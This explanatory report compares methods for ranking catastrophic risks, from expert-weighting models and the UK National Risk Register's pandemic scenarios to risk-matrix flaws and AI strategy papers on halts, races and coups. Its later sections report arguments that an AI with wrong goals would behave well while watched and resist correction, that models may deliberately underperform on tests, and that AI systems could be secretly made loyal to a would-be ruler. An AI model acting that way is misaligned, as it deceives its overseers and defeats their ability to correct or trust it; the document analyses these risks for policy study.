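The tournament's medians weight every participant equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, proposed an alternative in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). In his "classical model", experts also answer a set of calibration questions, often about ten, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Experts who do well on these get more weight on the questions of interest.

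For each quantity, an expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If s is the share of true values that landed in each bin and p is the share that should have, the mismatch is:

I = sum of s × ln(s / p) over the four bins

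The accuracy score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With N questions, the analyst finds it by comparing 2 × N × I to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but is zero if the accuracy score is below a cutoff. The analyst usually chooses the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score.

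Suppose two experts answer ten questions. The first expert's bins contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values, for an accuracy score of 0.83. The second expert's bins contain 2, 3, 2 and 3. This expert is overconfident, with half of the true values falling outside the stated ranges, and scores 0.014. If both experts' ranges are equally narrow, the first gets about 60 times the weight of the second.

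Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 studies that professional clients had commissioned. They set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on the combined score for accuracy and information. Equal weights did better on accuracy alone, so the advantage came from the narrower ranges that performance weights produced, which were about twice as informative.

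An earlier test was less favourable. In 2008 Robert Clemen left out one calibration question at a time and found that performance weights beat equal weights in only nine of 14 studies. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about a fifth of the time. Cooke replied that this method is biased against performance weights. Critics also object that the accuracy score is so steep that one or two experts often receive nearly all the weight, based on about ten questions. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who favoured equal weights in a 2015 paper, doubted that success on calibration questions carries over to the questions that matter. Calibration questions can be very similar to the real ones when experts are assessing a volcano or a bridge, but none closely resembles a question about human extinction.

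In this tournament, the choice of calibration questions could change which risk ranks first for catastrophe. If an analyst used only the questions on AI benchmarks, the experts, who ranked AI first, would probably get more weight. Using only the green technology questions would probably give more weight to the superforecasters, who ranked nuclear weapons first. Using all 38 questions would favour neither group by much.

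### Records and events that happen at most once

A record of forecasting AI progress helps estimate how soon powerful systems will arrive, but an estimate of AI catastrophe also depends on what happens after that. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their chance of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% if human-level AI arrived by 2070, while AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was about nine times the superforecasters' without this assumption and six times with it. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what advanced AI would do, which the benchmark questions did not test.

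Judging forecasters by waiting to see whether disasters happen is slow, as it is for climate scenarios such as RCP8.5. If one group gives each of many independent threats a 5% chance and another gives each a 1% chance, 73 threats would have to pass without occurring before the record favoured the second group by 20 to 1. The tournament covered a handful of such threats, and nobody could score the forecasts if one of them caused human extinction.

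Researchers can check forecasts of smaller disasters much sooner. The panel's forecast of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage is a good test because both groups consider such an event likely by 2050, and researchers could ask similar questions about pandemics and nuclear weapons. Accurate forecasts would be decent evidence about which threats cause the most disasters of that size. They would be weaker evidence about extinction, since the superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons first at one threshold and AI first at the next.

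## Risk matrices and global surveys before the COVID-19 pandemic

The tournament's forecasters spent four months on a few threats, but governments have to compare dozens, from pandemics to bank failures. Many use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Each risk goes into one cell, and the worst risks are in the corner where both are high. From 2005 until just before the COVID-19 pandemic, British officials consistently described pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency risk facing the country. The pandemic made theirs one of the few rankings of catastrophes that can be checked against a real one.

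### How the UK grid places a risk

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment. Officials begin by turning each of its 95 entries into a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, it is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Pre-pandemic guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) later published, explains that without a common rule, officials might compare the best case for some risks with the worst case for others.

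The department responsible for a risk then estimates the chance that its scenario will happen at least once in a set period. It also scores the harm on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The most severe consequences drive the overall impact score. The table shows the bands for likelihood, deaths and economic cost from the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025).

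| Score | Chance in the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The bands for likelihood and deaths rise about fivefold at each step, while the bands for money rise tenfold. The implied price of a death therefore rises from about £1 million at the bottom of level 2 to £10 million at the bottom of level 5.

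Officials assess accidents and natural hazards over five years but attacks over two, because malicious threats change faster. This can give the less likely of two risks a higher likelihood score. A cyber attack with a 4.9% chance over two years scores 3 for likelihood, and a flood with a 6% chance over five years scores 4. But if the yearly chance of the attack stays constant, its chance over five years is about 12%, twice the flood's.

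BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) points out that a pandemic and a failure of the water supply share the worst position in the 2026 grid. Both are rated as having a catastrophic impact and a 5–25% chance of happening. A year earlier, the register had put water failure in the lowest row for impact. The government attributes the change to further analysis, which found much larger effects on essential services than it had expected.

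### Two scenarios for infectious disease

Before 2020, the classified assessment had two entries for human infectious disease, pandemic influenza and "emerging infectious disease". The second covered new diseases other than influenza, and the health department based it on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that killed fewer than 800 people worldwide. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, gives the figures that officials assumed for the UK. In these figures, "casualties" means people harmed but not killed.

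| Assessment | Influenza deaths | Influenza casualties | Emerging disease deaths | Emerging disease casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | Half the population | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |

By the end of 2023, the UK had recorded more than 230,000 deaths involving COVID-19. Officials had ranked a pandemic as the top risk, but in 2019 they expected an emerging disease, such as a new coronavirus, to kill about 200 people. The recorded toll was over 1,100 times that figure and a little over a quarter of the figure they had assumed for influenza.

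The two entries also used different baselines. The influenza scenario assumed that government action would not reduce the toll, because officials couldn't predict how well countermeasures would work against an unknown virus. The emerging disease scenario assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. The two estimates were therefore hard to compare, even though they followed a rule meant to make risks comparable.

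The COVID-19 death toll reflects lockdowns and vaccines, so it is not directly comparable with the influenza figure. In March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that an uncontrolled epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain. By that estimate, COVID-19 was much closer to the influenza scenario than the recorded deaths suggest.

The advice Matt Hancock received when he became health secretary in 2018 had a similar mismatch between likelihood and impact. Officials told him that the chance of a pandemic was 3% a year, based on three pandemics in the twentieth century, and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. Multiplying the two gives 22,500 deaths a year, which overstates the expected toll because the 3% covered any pandemic and only an exceptionally bad one would kill 750,000 people. The influenza pandemic of 1918, the deadliest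 of the three, killed about 228,000 people in Britain, which then had a smaller population.

### What the Inquiry found

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry lists reliance on a single scenario as the first of five major flaws in British risk assessment. Officials assumed that preparing for influenza would prepare the country for any pandemic. They also planned mainly to cope with illness and death rather than to stop the disease from spreading, and gave too little thought to large-scale testing, contact tracing and isolation.

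The figure of 200 deaths implied more certainty than the expert advice supported. In 2013, the government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens said an outbreak of a new respiratory disease was likely, but that "no estimate of likelihood or impact could at this stage be suggested". The health department nevertheless used SARS as the only basis for its scenario. The Inquiry calls this a significant error and rejects the argument that COVID-19 was an unforeseeable "black swan". SARS and MERS, another coronavirus disease, had already shown that a coronavirus pandemic was possible.

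Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit that produced the assessments, told the Inquiry that the unit lacked the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios. She also said the system was meant to identify useful capabilities and adapt them quickly in an emergency. These are reasonable grounds for using one scenario for most risks on a long list, but they are weaker for the risk that officials had ranked first for well over a decade. A second pandemic scenario would have been worth the extra work.

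Warnings about the method also predated COVID-19. Deirdre Hine's 2010 review of the response to swine flu recorded unease that people might read the reasonable worst case as a prediction. In 2021, the Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the assessment and recommended using a range of scenarios for each risk and giving likelihood less weight when setting priorities. The Inquiry agreed on both points. Giving likelihood less weight would not have changed much for pandemics, since they already ranked at the top, and the more serious problem was that planners prepared for the wrong pandemic scenario.

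The grid also plotted each risk as a separate dot, so even an accurate grid would not show how one emergency can lead to another. Lockdown contributed to the 25% fall in UK output between February and April 2020, but the pandemic assessment didn't cover the risks of lockdown. The Inquiry recommends that governments analyse such combined effects and take account of prevention.

### The pandemic entry since 2020

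The government has since made its pandemic scenario more general. The Cabinet Office's *Pandemic* page, from the 2023 register, describes an uncontrolled respiratory disease that makes half the population ill and kills 2.5% of those who fall ill, up to 840,000 people. It lists a novel coronavirus, an enterovirus and a sexually transmitted infection as variations. The assumed death toll is close to the 2019 figure for influenza, and the pandemic is still a single dot on the grid. The improvement is in the text, which calls for plans that cover several routes of transmission and for scalable contact tracing and testing.

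Emerging infectious disease still has its own entry, for outbreaks such as Ebola and hantavirus. In the 2026 grid it is in the same likelihood band as a pandemic but one row lower for impact.

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) gives a higher likelihood in its *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which also uses reasonable worst-case scenarios over five years. According to GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*, the assessment puts the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic above 25%. That would move the pandemic up a band in the national register and make it the only risk in the highest band for both likelihood and impact. The two estimates may refer to pandemics of different severity, since a pandemic of any kind is more likely than one that could kill 840,000 people.

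### AI as a chronic risk

AI does not appear on the grid because the register covers acute risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response. The government treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* already classed AI as a chronic risk in 2023, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

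The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in 2025, covers 26 chronic risks. Its team thought the usual scoring of probability and impact was less effective for such broad, lasting problems. They gathered evidence, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another. The AI entry focuses on the most capable general-purpose systems, which it says could help people design biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks, commit fraud and spread disinformation. It also discusses job losses and an international arms race, but doesn't describe an AI system escaping human control.

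In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied that officials keep all risks under review and noted that AI is listed as a chronic risk. The UK government's guide to the July edition names several new entries, including digital resilience failure and interference in democracy, but none for loss of control.

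Officials responsible for acute risks must now show how chronic risks make them worse. If AI makes a biological attack more likely, the attack should be placed at a higher likelihood on the risk matrix. This is a sensible way to handle misuse, because an attack needs much the same emergency response whether or not AI helped the attackers. It works less well for a sudden loss of control over AI, which would fit the government's definition of an acute risk but has no entry in the register. The approach also prevents anyone from using the register to judge whether AI is a greater danger than a pandemic.

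### The World Economic Forum's rankings

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, ranks AI against other dangers. *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 1,300 people from business, government, universities and civil society, who rated 33 risks. They scored the "likely impact (severity)" of each from 1 to 7, once over two years and once over ten, and the Forum ranked the risks by their average scores. As with other ordinal scales, averaging the scores treats the steps between them as equal.

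In earlier editions of the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report, survey respondents rated likelihood and impact separately. In the 2020 edition, published in mid-January, infectious disease ranked tenth for impact over the next decade and was not in the top ten for likelihood. It had also ranked tenth for impact in 2018 and 2019, and second in 2015, soon after the height of the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In January 2021 it ranked first for impact and fourth for likelihood.

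Some of that last rise was justified, because respondents were rating a pandemic already under way. But the earlier fall from second to tenth is hard to explain by a drop in the danger of new diseases. The ranking seems to have followed the news, and a government that relied on it would have lowered the priority of pandemics in the years just before one began. The British register did better here because it kept pandemic influenza at the top throughout.

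In its 2026 report, the World Economic Forum ranks "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk. Only extreme weather, loss of biodiversity, critical change to Earth systems and misinformation rank higher on the ten-year list. Other frontier technologies, such as quantum computing, rise only from 33rd to 25th.

AI's rise of 25 places could reflect only a small change in score if many risks have similar averages. The wording also combines likelihood and severity, so someone might give AI a low two-year score because serious harm is unlikely that soon, or because any harm would be mild.

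AI ranks much higher in the short term on a third question in the same survey, which asked respondents which risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) puts AI eighth in its chapter on the results, with 4% of the choices, or roughly 50 people. A small group of very worried respondents can move a risk up this list while hardly changing its average severity, so AI can rank eighth for the coming year and 30th for the next two without anyone contradicting themselves.

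### When a grid gets the order wrong

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined the mathematics of grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Many grids colour their cells green, yellow and red for low, medium and high priority. Cox set out three conditions that the colours should meet if they are to agree with expected loss (probability times loss):

- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell has a higher expected loss than every risk in a green cell.
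- **Betweenness:** a small increase in probability and loss cannot move a risk straight from green to red without passing through an intermediate colour.
- **Consistent colouring:** cells that cover similar expected losses have the same colour, as far as possible.

These conditions rule out many grids in common use, although they sound modest. Cox showed that if both axes start at zero, a grid of at least three by three can meet all three conditions only if its lowest row and lowest column are entirely green. This is because the lowest likelihood band includes probabilities close to zero, where even a huge loss has a tiny expected value. A planner worried about human extinction would find it hard to accept that every event in the rarest band is a low priority. The obvious fix is to split that band into several, which requires someone to estimate how rare the event is.

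Even a grid that meets the first condition can rank risks badly. In one of Cox's examples, probability and loss each run from 0 to 1, with a boundary at 0.5. A risk is low if both values are below the boundary, high if both are above it, and medium otherwise. Suppose more probable risks cause smaller losses, with probability equal to 0.75 minus loss. A risk with a probability of 0.65 and a loss of 0.10 is medium, and its expected loss is 0.065. A risk with a probability of 0.35 and a loss of 0.40 is low, but its expected loss is 0.14, more than twice as high.

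On that line, every medium risk has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so a planner would do better choosing at random. National registers may be prone to this pattern because few events are both common and catastrophic, and officials leave out those that are both rare and mild. Among many of the remaining risks, higher likelihood goes with lower impact, and grids perform worst under that condition.

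The UK's bands can produce the same kind of error. If deaths alone determine the impact score, a 4.9% chance of 1,000 deaths scores 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact, with an expected toll of 49 deaths. A 5.1% chance of 201 deaths scores 4 on both scales, so it ranks as worse, though its expected toll is about 10.

In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014), Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel studied grids from the oil and gas industry and showed that the order of risks can depend on arbitrary choices, such as where one category ends and the next begins. For the two risks above, moving the likelihood boundary from 5% to 6% and the impact boundary from 200 deaths to 250 would give both a likelihood score of 3, but the first would score 4 for impact and the second 3. The first would then rank as worse, even though the evidence about both risks had not changed.

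The UK scale lacks the boundary that matters most for catastrophes, an upper limit on its top band for deaths, which starts just above 1,000. If the bands continued to rise fivefold, the recorded COVID-19 toll would be at level 8, the 840,000 deaths in the pandemic scenario at level 9, and the death of everyone in the country at level 11. On the actual scale, all of these score 5, the same as an accident that kills 1,001 people.

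Many organisations also multiply the impact and likelihood scores. In the 2026 grid, a terrorist attack in a public place scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, while a pandemic scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so both have a product of 20. But a pandemic with a 5% chance of causing 840,000 deaths has an expected toll of 42,000, while an attack in the fourth band for deaths would kill at most 1,000 people even if it were certain to happen.

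Multiplying the scores is also wrong when the bands rise by a constant factor. One step up on either UK scale makes the expected toll about five times larger, so adding the scores comes closer to the right order. For example, a 0.1% chance of 2,000 deaths scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and its expected toll is 2 deaths. A 0.45% chance of 90 deaths scores 2 and 3, and its expected toll is about 0.4. Adding the scores gives 6 and 5, which ranks the two risks correctly, but multiplying them gives 5 and 6, which reverses the order.

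### What grids are good for

Supporters of risk matrices see them mainly as a first filter. The international standard IEC 31010 describes the matrix as a way to screen many risks for those that need closer analysis, and lists ease of use and quick ranking among its strengths. The UK government adds that common scales let planners compare very different threats, and that panels of outside experts challenge the scores. An official may learn more about a risk by defending its score to a panel of hospital managers and engineers than from the score itself.

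The grid also matters less if planners use it to find needs that many emergencies share. Floods, cyber attacks and pandemics can all interrupt essential services, and the government keeps stockpiles and response teams for such common effects. Planners can see that hospitals need generators without knowing whether a flood ranks above a cyber attack.

Screening works well when risks are far apart. A risk that is higher on both axes has a higher expected loss, provided the scores are accurate and cover the same period. In the 2026 grid, at least 42 of the other 72 plotted risks are below a pandemic on both impact and likelihood, so an official can safely rank a pandemic above them without further arithmetic. The grid is much less useful for choosing between risks that sit close together on it, or between a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance. In Cox's analysis, typical grids could correctly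 and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

This supports using a grid to shortlist risks and a different method to rank the shortlisted risks, but not using a grid to shortlist catastrophes if it gives 1,001 deaths and a million deaths the same score.

### Absolute estimates for AI

Engineers in high-risk industries often use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely each chain of events is and how much harm it would do. The method gained prominence in the Apollo space programme and is now common in nuclear power. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for companies and regulators that need to judge a particular AI system.

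An assessor starts with the features of the system, such as its capabilities, specialist knowledge and the tools it can use, and looks for hazards that each might create. The assessor then traces how each hazard could lead to harm in society. For a risk such as unauthorised access to private data, the assessor combines a theory of how the system might gain access with tests of whether it can. The assessor then places likelihood and severity in broad numerical bands and records the evidence and assumptions for each. A workbook combines the results into a report card for the whole system.

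The bands represent quantities, such as ranges of probabilities. A critic can therefore dispute a particular number, and an assessor can add up risks or compare them with those of another technology. Recording each step also makes it easier to find the assumption responsible for ranking one outcome above another. Such a record would have improved the British assessment of emerging diseases, because its low estimate of deaths depended on the assumption that contact tracing would work.

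The estimates are still coarse. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest bands up to an order of magnitude wide, because there is little or no historical data on the worst outcomes. If likelihood is between 0.1% and 1%, and the toll is between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths, the expected toll could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 deaths. Two risks in the same pair of bands could therefore differ by a factor of 100, compared with about 25 in the middle of the UK grid. Wider bands are reasonable when so little is known, and they can extend up to the death of everyone, but they often won't show which of two AI catastrophes ranks higher.

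AI also lacks the structure that makes the method reliable elsewhere. Engineers can estimate the chance of an accident at a power station from the failure rates of its pumps, valves and generators. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can break a modern AI system into parts like this, and that it may fail in new ways as it learns or as its developers update it. The probabilities of the most extreme outcomes still come from expert judgment, and assessors who disagree about whether an AI system would resist human control will put the same pathway in different bands.

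## Rankings by argument: what AI strategy papers call the worst outcome

Many rankings in AI strategy papers also depend on whether the author expects an AI system to resist human control. Most authors rank outcomes by argument. They describe where a policy would lead, explain what would go wrong, and name the outcome they most want to avoid. Readers can test such a ranking by finding its premises and changing them one at a time.

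Barnett and Scher rate each scenario and list the assumptions that readers are most likely to reject. The two that most affect the order are that aligning a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at almost everything) is very hard, and that governments could enforce a halt.

### Four responses to advanced AI

| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
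| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The US National Project would probably race to superintelligence by using AI systems to automate AI research. Barnett and Scher rate loss of control High because noticing and solving safety problems both take time, so a rushed project would solve only the easiest ones. They rate war High because other countries would see the project as a bid for dominance, and their examples include a Russian threat of nuclear war. They rate lock-in High because the project aims to control everyone else's AI, and misuse Low because a single secure project could keep its systems away from terrorists.

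The paper also lists seven ways the project could fail, from losing the lead to China to an authoritarian power grab at home. The list makes success look unlikely, but not every failure on it would be a catastrophe. For example, the project could stall for lack of chips without hurting anyone. The paper gives no similar list for the halt, so readers may overrate the project's dangers relative to the halt's, as people tend to do when one outcome is described in more detail than another.

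Under Light-Touch, which is close to the present arrangement, companies race one another, and powerful models reach people who want biological weapons through theft or open release. Barnett and Scher doubt that protective technology will keep up, as supporters of this path hope, because some weapons are much easier to build than to defend against. They rate the risk of war only Mid because private companies alarm China less than a military project would. They also expect governments to step in eventually, so the long-run danger of Light-Touch depends partly on which of the other responses replaces it.

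The Threat of Sabotage requires an awkward level of security, strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for foreign governments to see in and interfere. Those governments must also act within the "breakout time", the time a rival needs to secretly get dangerously far ahead. Even if the threat prevents a military race, countries might still build superintelligence for the money.

A halt would last until researchers knew how to proceed safely, which could take decades. Its worst rating is Mid, for lock-in, because someone has to control the world's advanced chips. That rating covers two different futures. MIRI considers the danger fairly low if countries agree on the controls early, and more severe if one country imposes them after winning a race.

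The US project and Light-Touch are both rated High for loss of control, so anyone who cares most about extinction still needs a second criterion to rank them. The US project comes last if that criterion is lock-in, and Light-Touch comes last if it is misuse.

### How much depends on alignment

Barnett and Scher mostly refer readers elsewhere for the argument that people would lose control, which MIRI's *The Problem* sets out. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour, which doesn't let them choose or inspect the goals that produce it. An AI with the wrong goals would have reason to behave well while it was being watched, and to resist correction once it was powerful enough. Developers usually learn from failures, but a failure with superintelligence might leave nobody alive to do so. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response,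 whereas the forecasting tournament's AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100.

This premise also leads Barnett and Scher to conclude that nobody wins a race. If a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, it makes little difference whether the United States or China builds it. But if alignment is fairly easy, the winner matters a great deal, because the superintelligence will do what the winner wants. The premise therefore affects both how likely extinction seems and how much to fear losing to a rival.

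The strongest part of the case for a halt is that a halt is easier to reverse than a mistake with superintelligence. Governments can lift the halt if alignment turns out to be easy, though people will have lost years of medical and economic benefits. If companies have already built superintelligence and alignment turns out to be hard, the harm may be irreversible. The argument is weaker if the institutions that enforce the halt refuse to give up their power.

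### Whether a halt would hold

Governments could enforce a halt mainly by controlling chips. Training the most capable models takes many thousands of advanced chips, which few companies can make and which are hard to hide in large numbers. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and more countries may learn to make advanced chips. Barnett and Scher also discuss controlling research, and even dismantling part of the chip supply chain to lengthen the breakout time.

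The paper lists "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of a halt, yet rates the risks of loss of control, misuse and war under one as Low. These ratings seem to describe a halt that works, while the US project's ratings reflect many of the ways it could go wrong. It would be fairer to compare an attempt to halt with an attempt to win.

The possibility that a halt fails doesn't necessarily change the ranking. If a failed halt returns the world to a race, then trying for a halt gives some chance of success and otherwise leads to the same race, so it is better than a certain race whenever a halt is better than a race. The ranking can change only if a failed halt is worse than an open race, perhaps because the developers still working are the ones who ignored the ban.

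Suppose, with invented numbers, that extinction has a 5% chance under a working halt, 30% in an open race and 50% after a failed halt. If p is the chance that the halt holds, trying for it reduces the risk of extinction when:

0.05p + 0.50(1 − p) < 0.30

This is true when p is above about 44%. An advocate of a halt therefore needs to show that a failed attempt wouldn't be much worse than no attempt, but not that enforcement would be perfect.

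### Papers with a different worst outcome

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They are about as pessimistic as Barnett and Scher about a rapid, fully automated race, and think people who let AI systems improve AI at full speed would probably lose control. But they reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the capabilities it would ban and nobody could verify that rivals had stopped.

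*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that tries to build superintelligence first can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert tampering, then move to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. Barnett and Scher's sabotage scenario is similar.

The best argument for MAIM is that it doesn't depend on how hard alignment is. A rival's superintelligence threatens other states whether or not its makers keep control of it, so those states have a reason to sabotage the project even if they don't trust one another or agree about AI. However, saboteurs have to find a secret project, just as treaty inspectors do. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on AI companies is easy, and they would add inspections later. With enough inspections, MAIM would resemble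 Barnett and Scher's off switch.

Hendrycks and colleagues also use "worst" in two senses. They expect a US superintelligence project would typically end in extreme escalation between states, but the worst outcome they foresee is that everyone dies. Barnett and Scher rate both MAIM and a race High for war, so their table doesn't show whether MAIM would carry less risk of escalation.

*Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, counts a dictatorship getting superintelligence first among the worst outcomes. Aschenbrenner thought AI as capable as people was plausible by 2027 and expected the US government to take charge of the work. He considered alignment unsolved but solvable, and wanted the United States far enough ahead that it could slow down when safety required it. The best argument for racing is that if rivals won't stop,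 a country that stops alone may leave the decision to someone less careful. But the plan also needs leaders who can tell how far ahead they are. Barnett and Scher point out that this is hard to measure, partly because developers or models may deliberately do badly on tests. According to MIRI, the world in April 2026 was still closer to the Light-Touch scenario than to the government project Aschenbrenner expected.

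*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research nonprofit Forethought, deals with the danger that a few people, or even one person, could use AI to seize a country. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. The paper argues that AI could remove this limit in three ways: by replacing those people with systems that obey one leader, by building a secret loyalty into systems that others trust, or by giving a few insiders sole access to superhuman planning and weapons design. Aligning AI would not remove the danger, because an AI that reliably obeys its operator will also obey an operator who wants to take over.

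Forethought's advice therefore conflicts with Aschenbrenner's. Forethought recommends avoiding a single centralised AI project unless centralisation is needed to reduce other risks. In *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post introducing the research, one of its authors imagines such a project in 2030. Its director replaces the staff with loyal AI systems, secretly makes later systems loyal to him, and eventually surrounds the White House with military robots.

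Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that these endgames are the right things to compare. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but they think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They point to a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. This is a serious objection to the other papers, because running a coup and defeating every human defence are extremely open-ended tasks. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence, and it would be useful whether or not superintelligence arrives.

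| Source | Worst outcome | Key premise | Baseline | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Scher | Extinction after loss of control | Alignment is very hard and a halt is feasible | Companies reach superintelligence soon | US security officials and AI policy researchers |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Extinction, with escalation more typical | States will sabotage a rival's bid for dominance | A sabotage standoff already exists | National security strategists |
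| Aschenbrenner | A dictatorship wins the race, or developers lose control | Alignment is solvable with a large enough lead | Fast progress and a determined rival | US officials and the technology industry |
| Forethought | A small group seizes lasting power | AI can replace the people rulers depend on | AI beats top experts, with no new safeguards | AI developers and democratic governments |
| Kapoor and colleagues | No single endgame | Institutions limit the speed of change | Fast progress, slower adoption | People who can reform institutions |

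The intended reader can affect which danger an author puts first. *AI-enabled coups* suggests that if fear of AI takeover doesn't persuade the world to slow down, fear of coups might, and would achieve many of the same goals. The post also calls coups comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected. Neglect is a good reason to work on a problem, because early work often achieves more, but it doesn't make the outcome worse.

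### A break-even point between a race and a halt

Some of these disagreements come down to arithmetic. Suppose a race carries a 30% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a permanent dictatorship or similar lock-in, while a halt carries 5% and 40%. These numbers are invented, and the two outcomes can't both happen. If extinction counts as 1 unit of harm and lock-in as L units, the race is worse when:

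0.30 + 0.10L > 0.05 + 0.40L

Subtracting 0.05 and 0.10L from both sides leaves 0.25 > 0.30L, so the race is worse only if L is below about 0.83. Even if two people agree on every probability, the one who thinks lock-in is half as bad as extinction should fear the race more, and the one who thinks they are equally bad should fear the halt more.

In general, if the race has the higher chance of extinction and the halt has the higher chance of lock-in, the break-even value of L is:

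(extinction in the race − extinction in the halt) ÷ (lock-in in the halt − lock-in in the race)

The next table changes the invented starting figures.

| Assumption | Race is worse when L is below |
|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.83 |
| Alignment is easier (race extinction 10%) | 0.17 |
| Alignment is harder (race extinction 60%) | 1.83 |
| The halt is leaky (halt extinction 20%) | 0.33 |
| The halt has better safeguards (halt lock-in 20%) | 2.5 |
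| Superintelligence has only a 50% chance of arriving | 0.36 |
| The halt is less likely than the race to cause lock-in (halt lock-in 5%) | Any value |

Views on alignment alone can change the ranking. At an L of 0.5, the halt is worse than a race with a 10% chance of extinction, but better than one with a 30% or 60% chance.

The 50% row represents the kind of doubt that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan raise, though they don't make this calculation. It halves every risk that requires a superintelligence but keeps the halt's chance of lock-in at 40%, on the assumption that governments would build the surveillance systems anyway. Those systems become harder to justify as superintelligence becomes less likely.

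The last row is closest to Barnett and Scher, who rate lock-in Mid for the halt and High for the US project. They would reject the starting figures, in which the halt is four times as likely as the race to cause lock-in. Under their ranking, the halt is better on both lock-in and extinction, so nobody needs to weigh dictatorship against extinction. A critic who wants to rank the halt last has to argue that enforcing it would endanger freedom more than a race for global dominance would.

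At the other extreme, a leader who fears defeat above all could accept an enormous risk. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and worry that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control. Even a 10% risk is more than 30,000 times the three-in-a-million limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set for igniting the atmosphere before the first atomic test. Suppose a race adds 20 percentage points to the chance of extinction but cuts the chance of domination by a rival from 50% to 10%. A leader who chooses the race for that reason treats domination as at least half as bad as everyone's death (0.20 ÷ 0.40).

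### Comparing lock-in with extinction

One way to estimate L is to ask how much of a good future's value would survive a lock-in. Let a good future be worth 1, extinction 0 and the locked-in future v. Extinction then loses 1 and lock-in loses 1 − v, so L equals 1 − v. At the starting figures, the race is worse if the locked-in future would keep more than about 17% of a good future's value. L exceeds 1 only if the locked-in future would be worse than extinction.

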